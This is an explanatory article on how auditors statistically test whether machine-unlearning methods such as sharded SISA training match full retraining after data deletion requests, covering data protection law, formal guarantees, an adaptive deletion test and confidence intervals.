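# Testing statistically whether a machine learning system honours data deletion requests

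## What does it mean for a trained model to honour a deletion request?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen records from a model already trained on them. Most of the interest in it comes from data protection law, which in Europe, California and elsewhere lets people ask a company to delete what it holds about them. A company can always comply by discarding the model and training a new one on the remaining records, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore devised cheaper ways to update the existing model, each with the claim that the result is as good as a newly trained model as far as the deleted records are concerned. Because training is partly random, this claim is about probabilities, and an auditor can test it statistically.

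### The legal right

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, but the right is not absolute. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, sets out the conditions in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. There are five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal claims and some kinds of research. In 2025, 32 regulators examined how organisations were applying the right. A total of 764 organisations answered their questionnaire, and the regulators rated compliance as "average". Some organisations were anonymising records instead of deleting them, and doing it badly. The California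 Consumer Privacy Act grants a version of the same right (Cianfarani and Cohen, *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, 2026).

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses what should happen to a model that a company has already trained. In the board's view, personal data may stay "absorbed" in a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) even when nobody designed the model to reproduce that data. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the chance of getting a person's training data out of it is insignificant, whether by direct extraction or through queries. Regulators have to judge this case by case. Where a company has used data unlawfully, they may order it to erase part of the dataset or, failing that, the whole dataset or even the model.

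France's regulator, the CNIL, makes the same distinction in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) ranks retraining as the most effective response to a request and lets companies collect requests and retrain periodically. If retraining would be disproportionate, the fallback is an output filter, which blocks certain answers without changing the model. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that correctly reports what public figures do. Retraining would be very expensive, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, a man discovers that a model built for insurers reveals details of his claim settlement, and the company must in principle offer him a solution.

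The British regulator, the ICO, is less confident in filters. It says in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that they may not be enough, because they do not remove the data from the model. But under the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, a company that erases someone's training data need not erase the models built on them, unless those models contain the data or allow someone to infer them. Researchers picked up a stricter-sounding sentence from the ICO's 2020 draft. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes it as saying that erasure "may not be possible without re-training the model". In the later guidance, that sentence applies only to models that store some training records by design.

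Regulators mostly ask whether someone could extract a person's data from the model. Unlearning researchers have mostly asked whether the model might just as well have come from training without that person's data. Not everyone thinks this second question is the right one, but it can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, and the tests start from it.

### Full retraining as the benchmark

Deleting a row from a database does not change a model already trained on it, because the model no longer uses the database after training. Suppose a company publishes the average spending of three customers who spent 10, 20 and 60 euros, which is 30 euros. If the biggest spender asks for deletion and the company removes the row, the published figure is still 30, although the two remaining customers average 15. The company can at least correct an average by subtracting the deleted customer's 60 euros from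 the total and dividing by two. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) describes an early unlearning method by Cao and Yang that works on this principle, for learning algorithms that can be rewritten in terms of a few sums.

Nobody can subtract a single record's contribution from a neural network's parameters, because nobody can measure it. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each of which starts from where the last one ended, so a record used early on affects everything after it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) found no prior work that measured what a single record contributes. In 2026 the CNIL still described tracing such contributions as a matter for research.

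In full retraining, the company runs its learning algorithm again, with fresh randomness, on only the records that remain, called the retain set. The deleted records, called the forget set, cannot influence the new model, so full retraining is the benchmark for unlearning algorithms that need less computation. Exact unlearning produces results with the same probability distribution as full retraining, while approximate unlearning only comes close to that distribution. A typical approximate method keeps the old model, shifts its parameters by a correction computed from the forget set, and adds random noise to mask whatever the correction missed. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method of this kind with a single correction step.

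The definition compares distributions of models, rather than the company's model with a single retrained one, because training is random. Training starts from random parameter values, takes the records in random order, and often runs in parallel threads whose timing nobody controls, so a company that trains twice on identical data gets two different models. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, a difference between two models does not prove that their training data differed, and models trained on different data may happen to coincide. Comparing the company's model with one retrained model therefore cannot refute or establish a deletion claim. One can instead compare how often the unlearning algorithm and full retraining each produce a model with a given property.

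### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a scheme that is exact and takes less computation than full retraining. Suppose a clinic has twelve patient records and wants a model that sorts new patients into high and low risk. It assigns each record at random to one of three shards; say that four records land in each. It then trains one sub-model per shard, without sharing information between them. To classify a new patient, the clinic runs all three sub-models on her details and takes a majority vote. If two predict "high" and one predicts "low", the ensemble's answer is "high".

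A patient in the second shard, Ms Berg, asks for deletion. The clinic removes her record from that shard and retrains its sub-model on the three remaining records. The other two sub-models were not trained on her record, so they stay as they are. Full retraining would have meant going through eleven records instead of three. Slicing can also save time. The clinic can train on each shard in portions and store the parameters after each one, then restart from the last copy saved before Ms Berg's record was used. Gupta and colleagues define a version of the scheme without slicing.

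The speed-up depends heavily on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues report a speed-up of 4.63 times on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times on images of house numbers, with accuracy falling by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a far harder image dataset, the speed-up was only 1.36 times, and the share of images for which the right label was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Sub-models trained on a twentieth of the data are weak, and voting recovers only some of the lost accuracy. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced the loss to about two points.

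The scheme is exact even though the clinic reuses two old sub-models and eleven old throws of the die. Removing Ms Berg's record leaves the other records where fair throws put them, and full retraining would also have placed them by fair throws, so both methods produce the same distribution of ensembles. The argument works only if her request did not depend on the throws.

### Requests that depend on the model

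A deletion request often depends, at least indirectly, on the published model, because people may want their data deleted because of what the model reveals about them. Gupta and colleagues imagine security researchers publishing an attack that identifies a particular group of people in the training data, after which many members of that group request deletion. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, Alice tries a new language model and sees no reason to object. She requests deletion some weeks and several updates later, when she learns that the model now reproduces her personal information.

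In the formal treatment, a single requester represents everyone who asks for deletion. The company publishes something about its model, such as the ensemble's answers or the sub-models themselves. The requester names a record to delete, the company updates the model and publishes again, and the process repeats. The requests are adaptive if they depend on anything the company has published, and non-adaptive if the requester could have written down the whole sequence beforehand. These definitions follow Gupta and colleagues. Cianfarani and Cohen allow a non-adaptive requester to look at the initial model before settling on a list, which Gupta and colleagues would count as adaptive.

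Suppose the clinic publishes its three sub-models, and a requester correctly guesses which records went into which shard and has all four records of the first shard deleted. Under SISA, the first sub-model is then certain to have no data, while the other two keep all of theirs. Full retraining would have assigned the eight remaining records to the three shards at random, and the chance that none landed in the first is (2/3)⁸, or about 4 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used a less extreme version of this deletion strategy in their test against SISA.

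As Gupta and colleagues observe, if an update is deterministic or uses only randomness drawn after the request arrives, the published model holds no hidden random choices for a requester to exploit. SISA, by contrast, relies on random choices made during training, and these leave traces in what the company publishes. The distinction has been in the literature since 2021, yet according to Cianfarani and Cohen non-adaptive definitions remain popular, and researchers often evaluate unlearning methods by deleting records chosen uniformly at random.

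### The guarantee as a formula

An unlearning guarantee puts a number on how far the outcome may stray from full retraining. Write $u_t$ for the request in round $t$ and $M_t^{\mathrm{un}}$ for the models that the unlearning algorithm produces in response, using whatever the company saved from earlier rounds (in SISA, the shards and the sub-models). Write $M_t^{\mathrm{re}}$ for the models that full retraining on the remaining records would produce. In the definition of Gupta and colleagues, a method is an (α, β, γ)-unlearning algorithm if, for every starting dataset, every requester and every round, with probability at least 1 − γ over the sequence of requests, all events $E$ satisfy

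$$\Pr[M_t^{\mathrm{un}}\in E\mid u_1,\dots,u_t]\;\le\;e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[M_t^{\mathrm{re}}\in E]+\beta .$$

For any property that a set of models may or may not have, the probability that the models have it after unlearning is at most e^α times the probability that they would have it after full retraining, plus β. This bound may fail for at most a portion γ of the request sequences. The vertical bar means that the left-hand probability is conditioned on the requests that actually came in, which matters because adaptive requests carry information about earlier random choices.

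If α is 0.1 and β is 0.01, a property that half of all full retrainings would produce may appear after unlearning in at most 56 per cent of cases, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. Allowing the clinic's mishap, in which a 4 per cent event became certain, would require an α of at least 3.2 with β at zero, and a guarantee with an α that large is very weak. When all three parameters are zero, the two distributions must be identical. Gupta and colleagues prove this for SISA against non-adaptive requesters, in a variant where each shard draws its records independently of the others.

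The inequality has the same form as differential privacy, a standard limit on how much any one input can change the distribution of an algorithm's output, but it applies in only one direction. Gupta and colleagues want to rule out events that would give an observer strong grounds for thinking that the company did not retrain, but they allow events that would persuade the observer that it did. An unlearning algorithm may therefore never produce some outcomes that full retraining occasionally produces. For example, if 1 per cent of retrained models have an unusual feature and unlearned models never do, the inequality can still hold with α at 0.1 and β at zero.

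A stricter form is common in work on certified unlearning. It carries the parameters (ε, δ) and demands both directions at once. With $P_{\mathrm{un}}$ for probabilities after unlearning and $P_{\mathrm{re}}$ for those under full retraining,

$$P_{\mathrm{un}}(E)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_{\mathrm{re}}(E)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\mathrm{re}}(E)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_{\mathrm{un}}(E)+\delta \quad\text{for every } E.$$

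Here the missing oddity is a violation whenever δ is below 0.01, because 1 per cent exceeds any multiple of zero. The two forms are equivalent in the perfect case, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. If no event may be more likely after unlearning than under retraining, none can be less likely. Pandey and colleagues, who work with two-sided guarantees, pass the retrained model through the same noise-adding step as the unlearned one so that the two are comparable.

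### Testing a guarantee

The tests work like a test of whether a coin is fair. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the coin has a one-half probability of landing heads. The tester tosses the coin 100 times, and the number of heads is the test statistic. A fair coin can give lopsided counts by chance, so the tester must decide in advance how often they are willing to wrongly reject a fair coin. This rate is the significance level, usually 5 per cent. Rejecting the null hypothesis at 39 heads or fewer, or at 61 or more, meets that limit because a fair coin gives such counts about 3.5 per cent of the time.

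A confidence interval gives more information than a verdict alone. If 100 tosses give 65 heads, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the coin's true rate of heads runs from roughly 56 to 74 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 cases out of 100. This one excludes 50 per cent, so the tester rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. With 54 heads, the interval runs from about 44 to 64 per cent. It includes 50 per cent but also 60 per cent, so the result does not show that the coin is fair. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false by a given amount. If a coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, a test with 100 tosses has a power of only about 46 per cent, so it would miss the bias more often than not. A test with 1,000 tosses would almost certainly detect it.

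For unlearning, each coin toss corresponds to one complete trial. The auditor trains the models with new random seeds, has the chosen records deleted, and notes whether the result has a certain property. The null hypothesis is that the guarantee holds. To test SISA, Gupta and colleagues choose a property that full retraining would produce exactly half the time, just as a fair coin lands heads half the time, and they count how often SISA produces it. The auditor falsifies the guarantee by rejecting the null hypothesis at the stated level.

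All this assumes an auditor who can rerun the training, which requires the company's code, its data or a fair substitute, and enough computing power for dozens or hundreds of runs. Such an auditor can sample as many trained models as needed, but is testing the algorithm and has to trust that the company used the same one for the model it sells. Most people don't have this access. Xue and colleagues note that most machine learning services run as opaque systems on the provider's servers, and they treat the access a test requires as one of seven dimensions for comparing verification methods. A customer or regulator who can only query one deployed model sees only one outcome of a random training process.

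Under the two-sided guarantee, a single model may provide little evidence of whether a deletion request was honoured. Pandey and colleagues consider an observer who receives one model and must decide whether it came from retraining (the null hypothesis) or from unlearning. They express the guarantee as a lower bound on the observer's error rates, which implies that the power of any test is at most e^ε times its significance level, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test at the 5 per cent level detects unlearning at most 13.6 per cent of the time, however many queries the observer sends, because all the answers come from the same trained model. Yet ε = 1 is far from perfect deletion, since it allows some events to be 2.7 times as likely as under retraining. An auditor who can rerun the training would see a discrepancy of that size within a modest number of trials, provided the event is not too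 rare. With a single model, the failures that stand out are gross ones, such as reproducing a deleted record word for word. Even then, the CNIL warns, the output may come from correlations in other people's data or from a search tool attached to the model.

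## How is the test built from sub-models, and why should retraining give one half?

An auditor who can rerun the training still has to choose which records to delete and which property of the resulting models to count. Under SISA, each remaining record stays in its original shard, whereas full retraining would assign it to a shard again at random. To test for this difference, Gupta and colleagues delete records so that half of the shards end up much emptier than the rest, then check whether the sub-models of the emptier shards have become worse.

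The test assumes that the company publishes its sub-models. Gupta and colleagues ran it on three standard collections of small images: CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). Each ensemble had two or six sub-models, all convolutional neural networks, a common type for images.

### One trial from start to finish

The company divides the training images into shards at random and trains one network, or sub-model, on each. The requester sees the trained sub-models but not the division, and has to guess it. This is possible because neural networks are often overconfident about the images they trained on. For each training image, the requester guesses the shard whose sub-model gives the correct label the highest probability. If the first sub-model gives "frog" a probability of 97 per cent for a picture of a frog and the second gives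 it 81 per cent, the requester guesses the first shard. This is a simple form of membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.

The requester then asks the company to delete every image they guessed was in the targeted shards, which are the first half of the shards (the first of two, or the first three of six). The company carries out the requests faithfully. Where a guess was wrong, it removes the image from the shard that actually holds it and retrains that shard's sub-model.

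Next, the auditor measures how accurate each sub-model is on images that were never in the training set (5,000 of them in the CIFAR-10 experiment). With $k$ shards and $a_j$ for the accuracy of sub-model $j$, the auditor compares the averages

$$A=\frac{2}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k/2}a_j \quad\text{(targeted)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad B=\frac{2}{k}\sum_{j=k/2+1}^{k}a_j \quad\text{(the others)},$$

and writes down 1 if $A<B$ and 0 otherwise. The next trial starts from nothing, with a new random division and new seeds. Gupta and colleagues ran 300 trials. The share of ones is an estimate of the indicator rate $q$, the probability that a trial gives a 1.

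The requester chooses all the deletions after looking once at the initial sub-models. This makes the requests adaptive under Gupta and colleagues' definition but not under Cianfarani and Cohen's. Whether a proof that an unlearning method is safe against non-adaptive requests covers this strategy therefore depends on which definition the proof uses.

In principle, each person could also apply the strategy alone, because the decision about an image depends only on that image and the sub-models. They would then be what Cianfarani and Cohen call individual requesters, who each decide from their own record and the published models, rather than collective requesters, who act on knowledge of the whole training set.

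### How weak guesses empty a shard

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with two shards of 8,000 images each, Gupta and colleagues guessed the right shard 65.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so this is a weak attack on one person's privacy, but it has a large effect when applied to 16,000 images at once.

Suppose for simplicity that the guesses divide evenly between the shards and are equally accurate for both. The requester then names about 8,000 images for deletion. Of these, 65.5 per cent, or 5,240, really are in shard one, and the other 2,760 are in shard two.

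| Images | Shard one (targeted) | Shard two |
|---|---|---|
| Before the requests | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Deleted | 5,240 | 2,760 |
| Left after unlearning with SISA | 2,760 | 5,240 |
| Left after full retraining | about 4,000 | about 4,000 |

If full retraining assigned each of the 8,000 remaining images by a separate coin toss, shard one would typically get 4,000 images, give or take about 45, and a shortfall of 1,240 would almost never occur.

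CIFAR-10 has ten classes of picture, so the first sub-model now has roughly 276 examples of each and the second has 524. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding lowered accuracy, especially on harder tasks, because each shard had fewer examples per class. The first sub-model will therefore usually do worse on new images. The images left in shard one are also unusual, because the other shard's network was more confident on each of them than the network that had trained on it. The accuracy comparison mixes the effects of having fewer images and having unusual ones, but this doesn't undermine the test, because full retraining would spread the images evenly and produce neither imbalance.

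On MNIST with two shards, only 54.0 per cent of the guesses were right, so out of every 1,000 images in each shard, the deletions leave 460 in the first and 540 in the second. This is probably because handwritten digits are easy to classify, so a trained network is almost as confident about new digits as about those it trained on. An easy task also makes accuracy less sensitive to the loss of some training images. For both reasons, the test should have less power on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

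With six shards, a guess can name the wrong shard and still help. If an image lies in shard one and the requester guesses shard two, the image still gets deleted from the targeted half. Let $p$ be the chance of naming the exact shard, and suppose that wrong guesses fall evenly on the other five, two of which are in the same half. The chance of naming the right half is then

$$p+\tfrac{2}{5}(1-p).$$

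A requester who names the exact shard 50 per cent of the time names the correct half 70 per cent of the time. One who guesses at random, with $p=1/6$, names the correct half 50 per cent of the time, so the deletions leave the two halves equally full on average.

Deleting half of a training set is far from normal operation. Bourtoule and colleagues cite research that puts the rate in practice at about one deletion request per million records. When they calculated how much time SISA saves, they assumed that each request is equally likely to affect any shard and that the shards stay roughly the same size. The requester in this test deliberately violates both assumptions. The test is still legitimate because the guarantee has to hold for every requester and after any number of requests, so one contrived requester is enough to refute it.

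The test is therefore of little use for ordinary volumes of requests. If the requester deleted only 100 of the images guessed to lie in shard one, about 65 would come from that shard and 35 from the other. That difference of about 30 images would be hard to distinguish from the chance differences of over 100 that independent coin tosses produce, and the accuracy of the sub-models would hardly change.

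### The symmetry argument

The auditor needs to know what $q$ would be under full retraining. Gupta and colleagues derive this value in one line from the symmetry of the random partition, without retraining anything.

Take any set of records that the deletions have left behind. Full retraining assigns these records to shards at random and trains every sub-model by the same recipe, each with its own new seed. Now pair each possible outcome with its mirror image, in which the first half of the shards and the second half have exchanged everything: records, seeds and therefore sub-models. An outcome and its mirror image are equally likely, because neither the assignment nor the training favours one shard over another. In the mirror image, the averages $A$ and $B$ have changed places. It follows that

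$$\Pr[A<B]=\Pr[B<A].$$

The only remaining possibility is a tie, and the three probabilities add up to one, so

$$q=\Pr[A<B]=\frac{1-\Pr[A=B]}{2},$$

which is one half if ties are negligible.

This argument holds whichever records remain. If the requester had deleted every frog, or all the clearest photographs, the retrained sub-models would be worse at recognising frogs, but those in both halves would be affected in the same way. The answer is one half for every possible set of remaining records, so it is also one half over many trials in which the requester deletes different records each time.

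The null hypothesis is that SISA satisfies the perfect guarantee, with α, β and γ all zero, even when the requests are adaptive. Under that guarantee, SISA must produce a 1 as often as full retraining does, which is half the time, so any other true rate contradicts it. The rate's distance from one half determines which weaker guarantees the auditor can also rule out.

The symmetry also holds for SISA if the requests are non-adaptive, but not if the requester saw the sub-models and chose images to delete because they seemed to lie in shard one. Given the list of deletions, a division and its mirror image are then no longer equally likely. In the CIFAR-10 case, the odds that a listed image came from shard one are about 1.9 to 1. SISA keeps the old division for the remaining images, so it keeps this bias.

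### What the argument requires

The two groups of shards must be the same size, so the test needs an even number of them. Suppose an auditor has three shards and compares one sub-model with the average of the other two. If one training run in ten fails badly and the others differ only by small random amounts, the single sub-model will come out worse in only about 46 per cent of retrainings, because the pair has two chances of including a failure. An auditor with an odd number of shards can leave one out.

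Ties lower the null value slightly because the auditor records them as 0. With 5,000 test images, accuracy moves in steps of 0.02 percentage points, so two sub-models can score the same. If the gap between two retrained sub-models has a standard deviation of one percentage point, or 50 images, ties occur in about 0.8 per cent of trials and the null value is 0.496 instead of 0.5. Recording ties as 0 makes it very slightly harder to show that the targeted sub-models come out worse too often. Tossing a fair coin for each tie would restore the null value to exactly one half.

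The company must also treat all shards alike. In one variant of SISA that Bourtoule and colleagues describe, a company that can predict who is likely to request deletion groups those people's records in small shards, so that it has less to retrain. Their framework also allows sub-models of different types in the same ensemble. In either case, exchanging the two halves would change the probabilities, and full retraining might favour one half. The auditor would then have to estimate the null value by retraining many times.

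Finally, the comparison must be with retraining that uses fresh randomness. If a company computed each record's shard from a secret key and the customer's number, then retrained with the same key, every remaining record would return to its old shard, and the shards would be as lopsided as before. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same choice for stored data in general. One can compare the state of a system after deletions with that of a system rebuilt from either the same random bits or new ones. The paper describes a type of hash table (a common way of storing records for fast lookup) that matches the first kind of rebuild perfectly but not the second.

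Much the same applies to SISA. If the company reused the old assignment of records to shards and the old training seed for each shard, retraining on the remaining records would reproduce SISA's ensemble exactly, and the test would have no difference to detect. Gupta and colleagues define the benchmark with fresh randomness, so keeping the old assignment counts as a difference.

### Why compare accuracies?

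An auditor could measure other things, such as the accuracy of the whole ensemble after the deletions, but nobody knows in advance what that accuracy should be under full retraining. Measuring that benchmark would require more training runs and add a second source of sampling error. With two shards, and with the company handling each trial's requests as a single batch, 300 trials take 1,200 network trainings, because each trial needs two before the deletions and two after. Measuring the benchmark in another 300 retrainings would add 600 more, which the symmetry argument makes unnecessary.

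The test compares the models' accuracy because the guarantee of Gupta and colleagues covers the models, not the company's internal records. Accuracy depends on how much data each model had, so it can reveal the imbalance between the shards. Comparing the shards' sizes would reveal it more directly, but a company could keep lopsided shards on its servers without violating the guarantee, as long as the models came out as they would under full retraining.

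The auditor could record the difference between $A$ and $B$ rather than only which is smaller. By the same symmetry, the average difference under full retraining is zero, and a test based on it might well need fewer trials. But the yes-or-no version fits the guarantee better, because the guarantee concerns the probabilities of events, and the auditor can insert the measured rate of the event "the targeted sub-models are less accurate" directly into the inequality. The number of ones also follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, however irregularly the accuracies vary.

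All of this depends on choosing the rule before seeing the results. An auditor who labelled the less accurate half "targeted" after seeing them would record a 1 in nearly every trial, even with perfect retraining. A subtler version of the same mistake is to try several statistics and report the most striking. If an auditor tests 20 independent statistics at the 5 per cent level, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis at least once is 64 per cent.

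The sub-model test allows few such choices because the deletion rule, the two groups and the direction of the comparison are fixed beforehand, and there is no threshold to adjust. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gupta and colleagues use a cutoff they chose by trying a range of values (grid search). The standard precaution with such a cutoff is to tune it on one set of trials and run the test on new ones.

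### The deleted records are gone

When this test rejects the guarantee, it is tempting to conclude that SISA secretly holds on to data. It doesn't. In the two-shard experiment, the requests hit both shards, so the company retrains both sub-models from new random parameters, using only images that nobody asked to delete. No deleted image takes part in training the final ensemble. And if the requests had not depended on the published models, SISA would have met its guarantee in full, provided that it assigns each record independently. (If the company forces the shards to be exactly equal, deleting a random selection leaves them slightly unequal, whereas retraining would make them equal again. But this favours neither half, so the indicator rate stays at one half.)

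The test would not detect even a company that ignored every request. That company's two sub-models would stay as they were, each trained on the 8,000 images randomly assigned to it. Each would be the less accurate one in half of all trials, so the indicator rate would be exactly one half. An auditor who suspects that a company is keeping records it was asked to delete needs a different statistic, such as the sub-models' confidence on the images that should have been deleted.

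Under SISA, deleting a record leaves a trace in how the remaining records are arranged. Computer scientists had studied such traces long before machine unlearning. They call a system "history independent" if the way it stores its data reveals nothing except the current contents. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a hash table that marks the place of a deleted entry with a "tombstone". Anyone who inspects the memory can tell that an entry was deleted and can learn its hash value, a code computed from the entry. A sorted list leaves no such mark, because its order depends only on its current contents. Cohen and colleagues argue that existing definitions of unlearning are weaker versions of history independence, applied to the trained model instead of stored data.

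In the CIFAR-10 example, the corresponding mark is one weak sub-model next to a stronger one. Someone who sees that pair can tell that the requests probably depended on the models, but this reveals far less than recovering a deleted photograph would. In principle, requests that depend on a published model can still carry information about a deleted person. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) constructs an extreme case, in which the requester chooses deletions based on what an early model reveals about a record. An outsider who knows the requester's habits, but has seen none of the requests, can then identify the record from the model published after its deletion. The unlearning algorithm in that example satisfies an even stricter guarantee than the one SISA fails here, so full retraining would have leaked the record too.

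## What do the confidence intervals refute, and what do they leave open?

Under full retraining, the targeted sub-models would come out less accurate than the others in half of all trials. Under SISA, this happened in more than four trials out of five in every experiment. Gupta and colleagues ran 300 trials on each of their three image collections, with two shards and again with six, and report a 95 per cent confidence interval for the indicator rate q in each case. These are the intervals for sub-models trained without the random noise that they add in other runs:

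| Dataset | Two shards | Six shards |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.947 to 0.987 | 0.890 to 0.952 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.976 to 0.999 | 0.819 to 0.899 |
| MNIST | 0.927 to 0.976 | 0.849 to 0.922 |

All six intervals exclude one half, so each experiment falsifies the claim that SISA matches full retraining perfectly when requests are adaptive. A single experiment would have been enough, because the guarantee has to hold for every dataset. Even for Fashion-MNIST with six shards, which has the lowest interval, a count this high would occur less than once in 10³⁵ attempts if the true rate were one half.

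The MNIST result with two shards is the most surprising, because the requester's guesses there were barely better than chance, yet the targeted sub-model was almost always the worse of the two. The MNIST intervals lie a little below the CIFAR-10 intervals, but they overlap, so the data don't establish a difference between the datasets.

### From a count to an interval

After $n$ trials the auditor has a count $X$ of ones. The standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, keeps every rate that is reasonably compatible with that count. Its lower limit $q_L$ is the rate at which $X$ or more ones would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper limit $q_U$ is the rate at which $X$ or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

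$$\sum_{k=X}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q_L^{\,k}(1-q_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{X}\binom{n}{k}q_U^{\,k}(1-q_U)^{n-k}=0.025 .$$

Each term is the probability of getting exactly $k$ ones. The solution usually has no formula, but any statistics package can find it quickly. In a worked example from *Confidence intervals*, part of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, an inspector finds four defective items among twenty. The 90 per cent interval for the true defect rate runs from 0.071 to 0.401, which is not symmetrical around the observed 0.20.

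Ten trials are few enough to check the result by hand. If the true rate is one half, 11 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences contain nine or more ones, a probability of 1.1 per cent. This is below 2.5 per cent, so the interval for nine ones, about 0.555 to 0.997, excludes one half. The probability of eight or more ones is 5.5 per cent, so the interval for eight includes one half.

If the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes one half, the auditor can reject a true rate of one half at the 5 per cent level. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that the interval consists of the values that a binomial test with equal tails does not reject. If the true rate is one half, the interval lies entirely above it at most 2.5 per cent of the time, and entirely below it at most 2.5 per cent of the time. With 300 trials, the auditor rejects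 one half if there are at least 168 ones or at most 132, and a fair coin gives such a count about 4.3 per cent of the time.

The actual error rate is below 5 per cent because counts are whole numbers and the exact method is always conservative. Thulin notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals for this reason, although they are wider than approximate ones. With 300 trials and a rate near one half, the extra width is about 3 per cent. NIST warns that "exact" refers to the use of the binomial distribution and does not mean the method is more accurate than good approximations such as Wilson's. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is a poor choice here because it would give an interval of zero width at 1 if all 300 trials gave a 1. The exact interval would run from 0.988 to 1.

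Gupta and colleagues do not name the formula for their confidence intervals, but the choice hardly matters for these results. For instance, a count of 292 ones gives an exact interval of 0.948 to 0.988, within a thousandth of the one published for CIFAR-10 with two shards.

All these methods require independent trials. If an auditor drew 30 random partitions and trained ten ensembles on each, the 300 results would provide much less information than 300 independent trials, because results from the same partition tend to agree. An interval computed as if they were independent would be too narrow.

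### Which weaker guarantees fail too?

A company could concede that SISA is imperfect and claim a weaker guarantee, with α, β or γ above zero. The same intervals refute some of these weaker claims. The calculations below use the published intervals, but Gupta and colleagues do not report the results.

Under full retraining the event "the targeted sub-models are less accurate" has a probability of at most one half. For all but a portion γ of the request sequences, the guarantee therefore limits its probability after unlearning to e^α/2 + β. In the remaining sequences the event might be certain. Taken together,

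$$q\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\alpha}+\beta+\gamma .$$

If the company claims α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, q can be at most 0.613, and all six intervals lie above that. For CIFAR-10 with two shards, the lower limit of the interval is 0.947. If α is zero, β and γ would have to add up to at least 0.447 to be compatible with that result. If β and γ are zero, e^α must be at least 1.894, so α must be at least about 0.64.

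The two-sided (ε, δ) definition, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) uses for certified unlearning and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) turns into a null hypothesis with one condition for each direction, gives a much larger number from the same data, because it also limits how much rarer an event may become. The opposite event, that the targeted sub-models are at least as accurate as the others, has a probability of at least one half under retraining. After SISA, its probability is at most 1 − 0.947, or 0.053. With δ at zero,

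$$0.5\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\times 0.053,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{0.5}{0.053}\approx 2.24 .$$

Allowing a δ of 0.1 only lowers this to about 2.02. The same arithmetic for all six experiments gives the following lower bounds, with the other parameters at zero:

| Experiment | Lower limit for q | α at least | ε at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two shards | 0.947 | 0.64 | 2.24 |
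| CIFAR-10, six shards | 0.890 | 0.58 | 1.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two shards | 0.976 | 0.67 | 3.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST, six shards | 0.819 | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| MNIST, two shards | 0.927 | 0.62 | 1.92 |
| MNIST, six shards | 0.849 | 0.53 | 1.20 |

The bounds on α are close together because they are near the largest value this statistic can give. A probability cannot exceed 1, and e^α/2 reaches 1 when α is ln 2, or about 0.69. The statistic therefore cannot refute a company's claim that α is 0.7, even if the targeted sub-models are worse in every trial. The limit is this low because the chosen event already has probability 1/2 under retraining, so its probability can at most double.

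To refute a larger α, an auditor needs an event that is rare under full retraining. With six shards, retraining treats all six sub-models alike, so each of the 20 possible sets of three is equally likely to be the three least accurate (leaving ties aside). The three targeted sub-models would therefore be the least accurate in one trial in 20. If that happened in 60 per cent of trials after unlearning, the ratio would be 12, and α would have to be at least about 2.5, before allowing for sampling error. Even if it happened in every trial, this event could only show that α is at least ln 20, or about 3.0.

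The number of trials limits how high a lower bound on ε the test can establish. If all 300 trials gave a 1, the exact lower limit for q would be 0.988 and the lower bound on ε would be 3.7. To show that ε is at least 5, an auditor would need about 1,100 trials, all giving a 1.

These bounds are slightly more cautious than they need to be, because they use only the lower limit for q, and the lower limit of a two-sided 95 per cent interval holds with 97.5 per cent confidence. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) uses one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds, which it describes as standard practice in audits of differential privacy. For 292 ones out of 300, a one-sided 95 per cent bound raises the lower limit from 0.948 to 0.952 and the bound on ε from 2.27 to 2.35. Audits designed to bound ε, such as the one in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), start with "ε is at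 most this value" as the null hypothesis instead of first testing for perfect deletion.

### How many trials does an auditor need?

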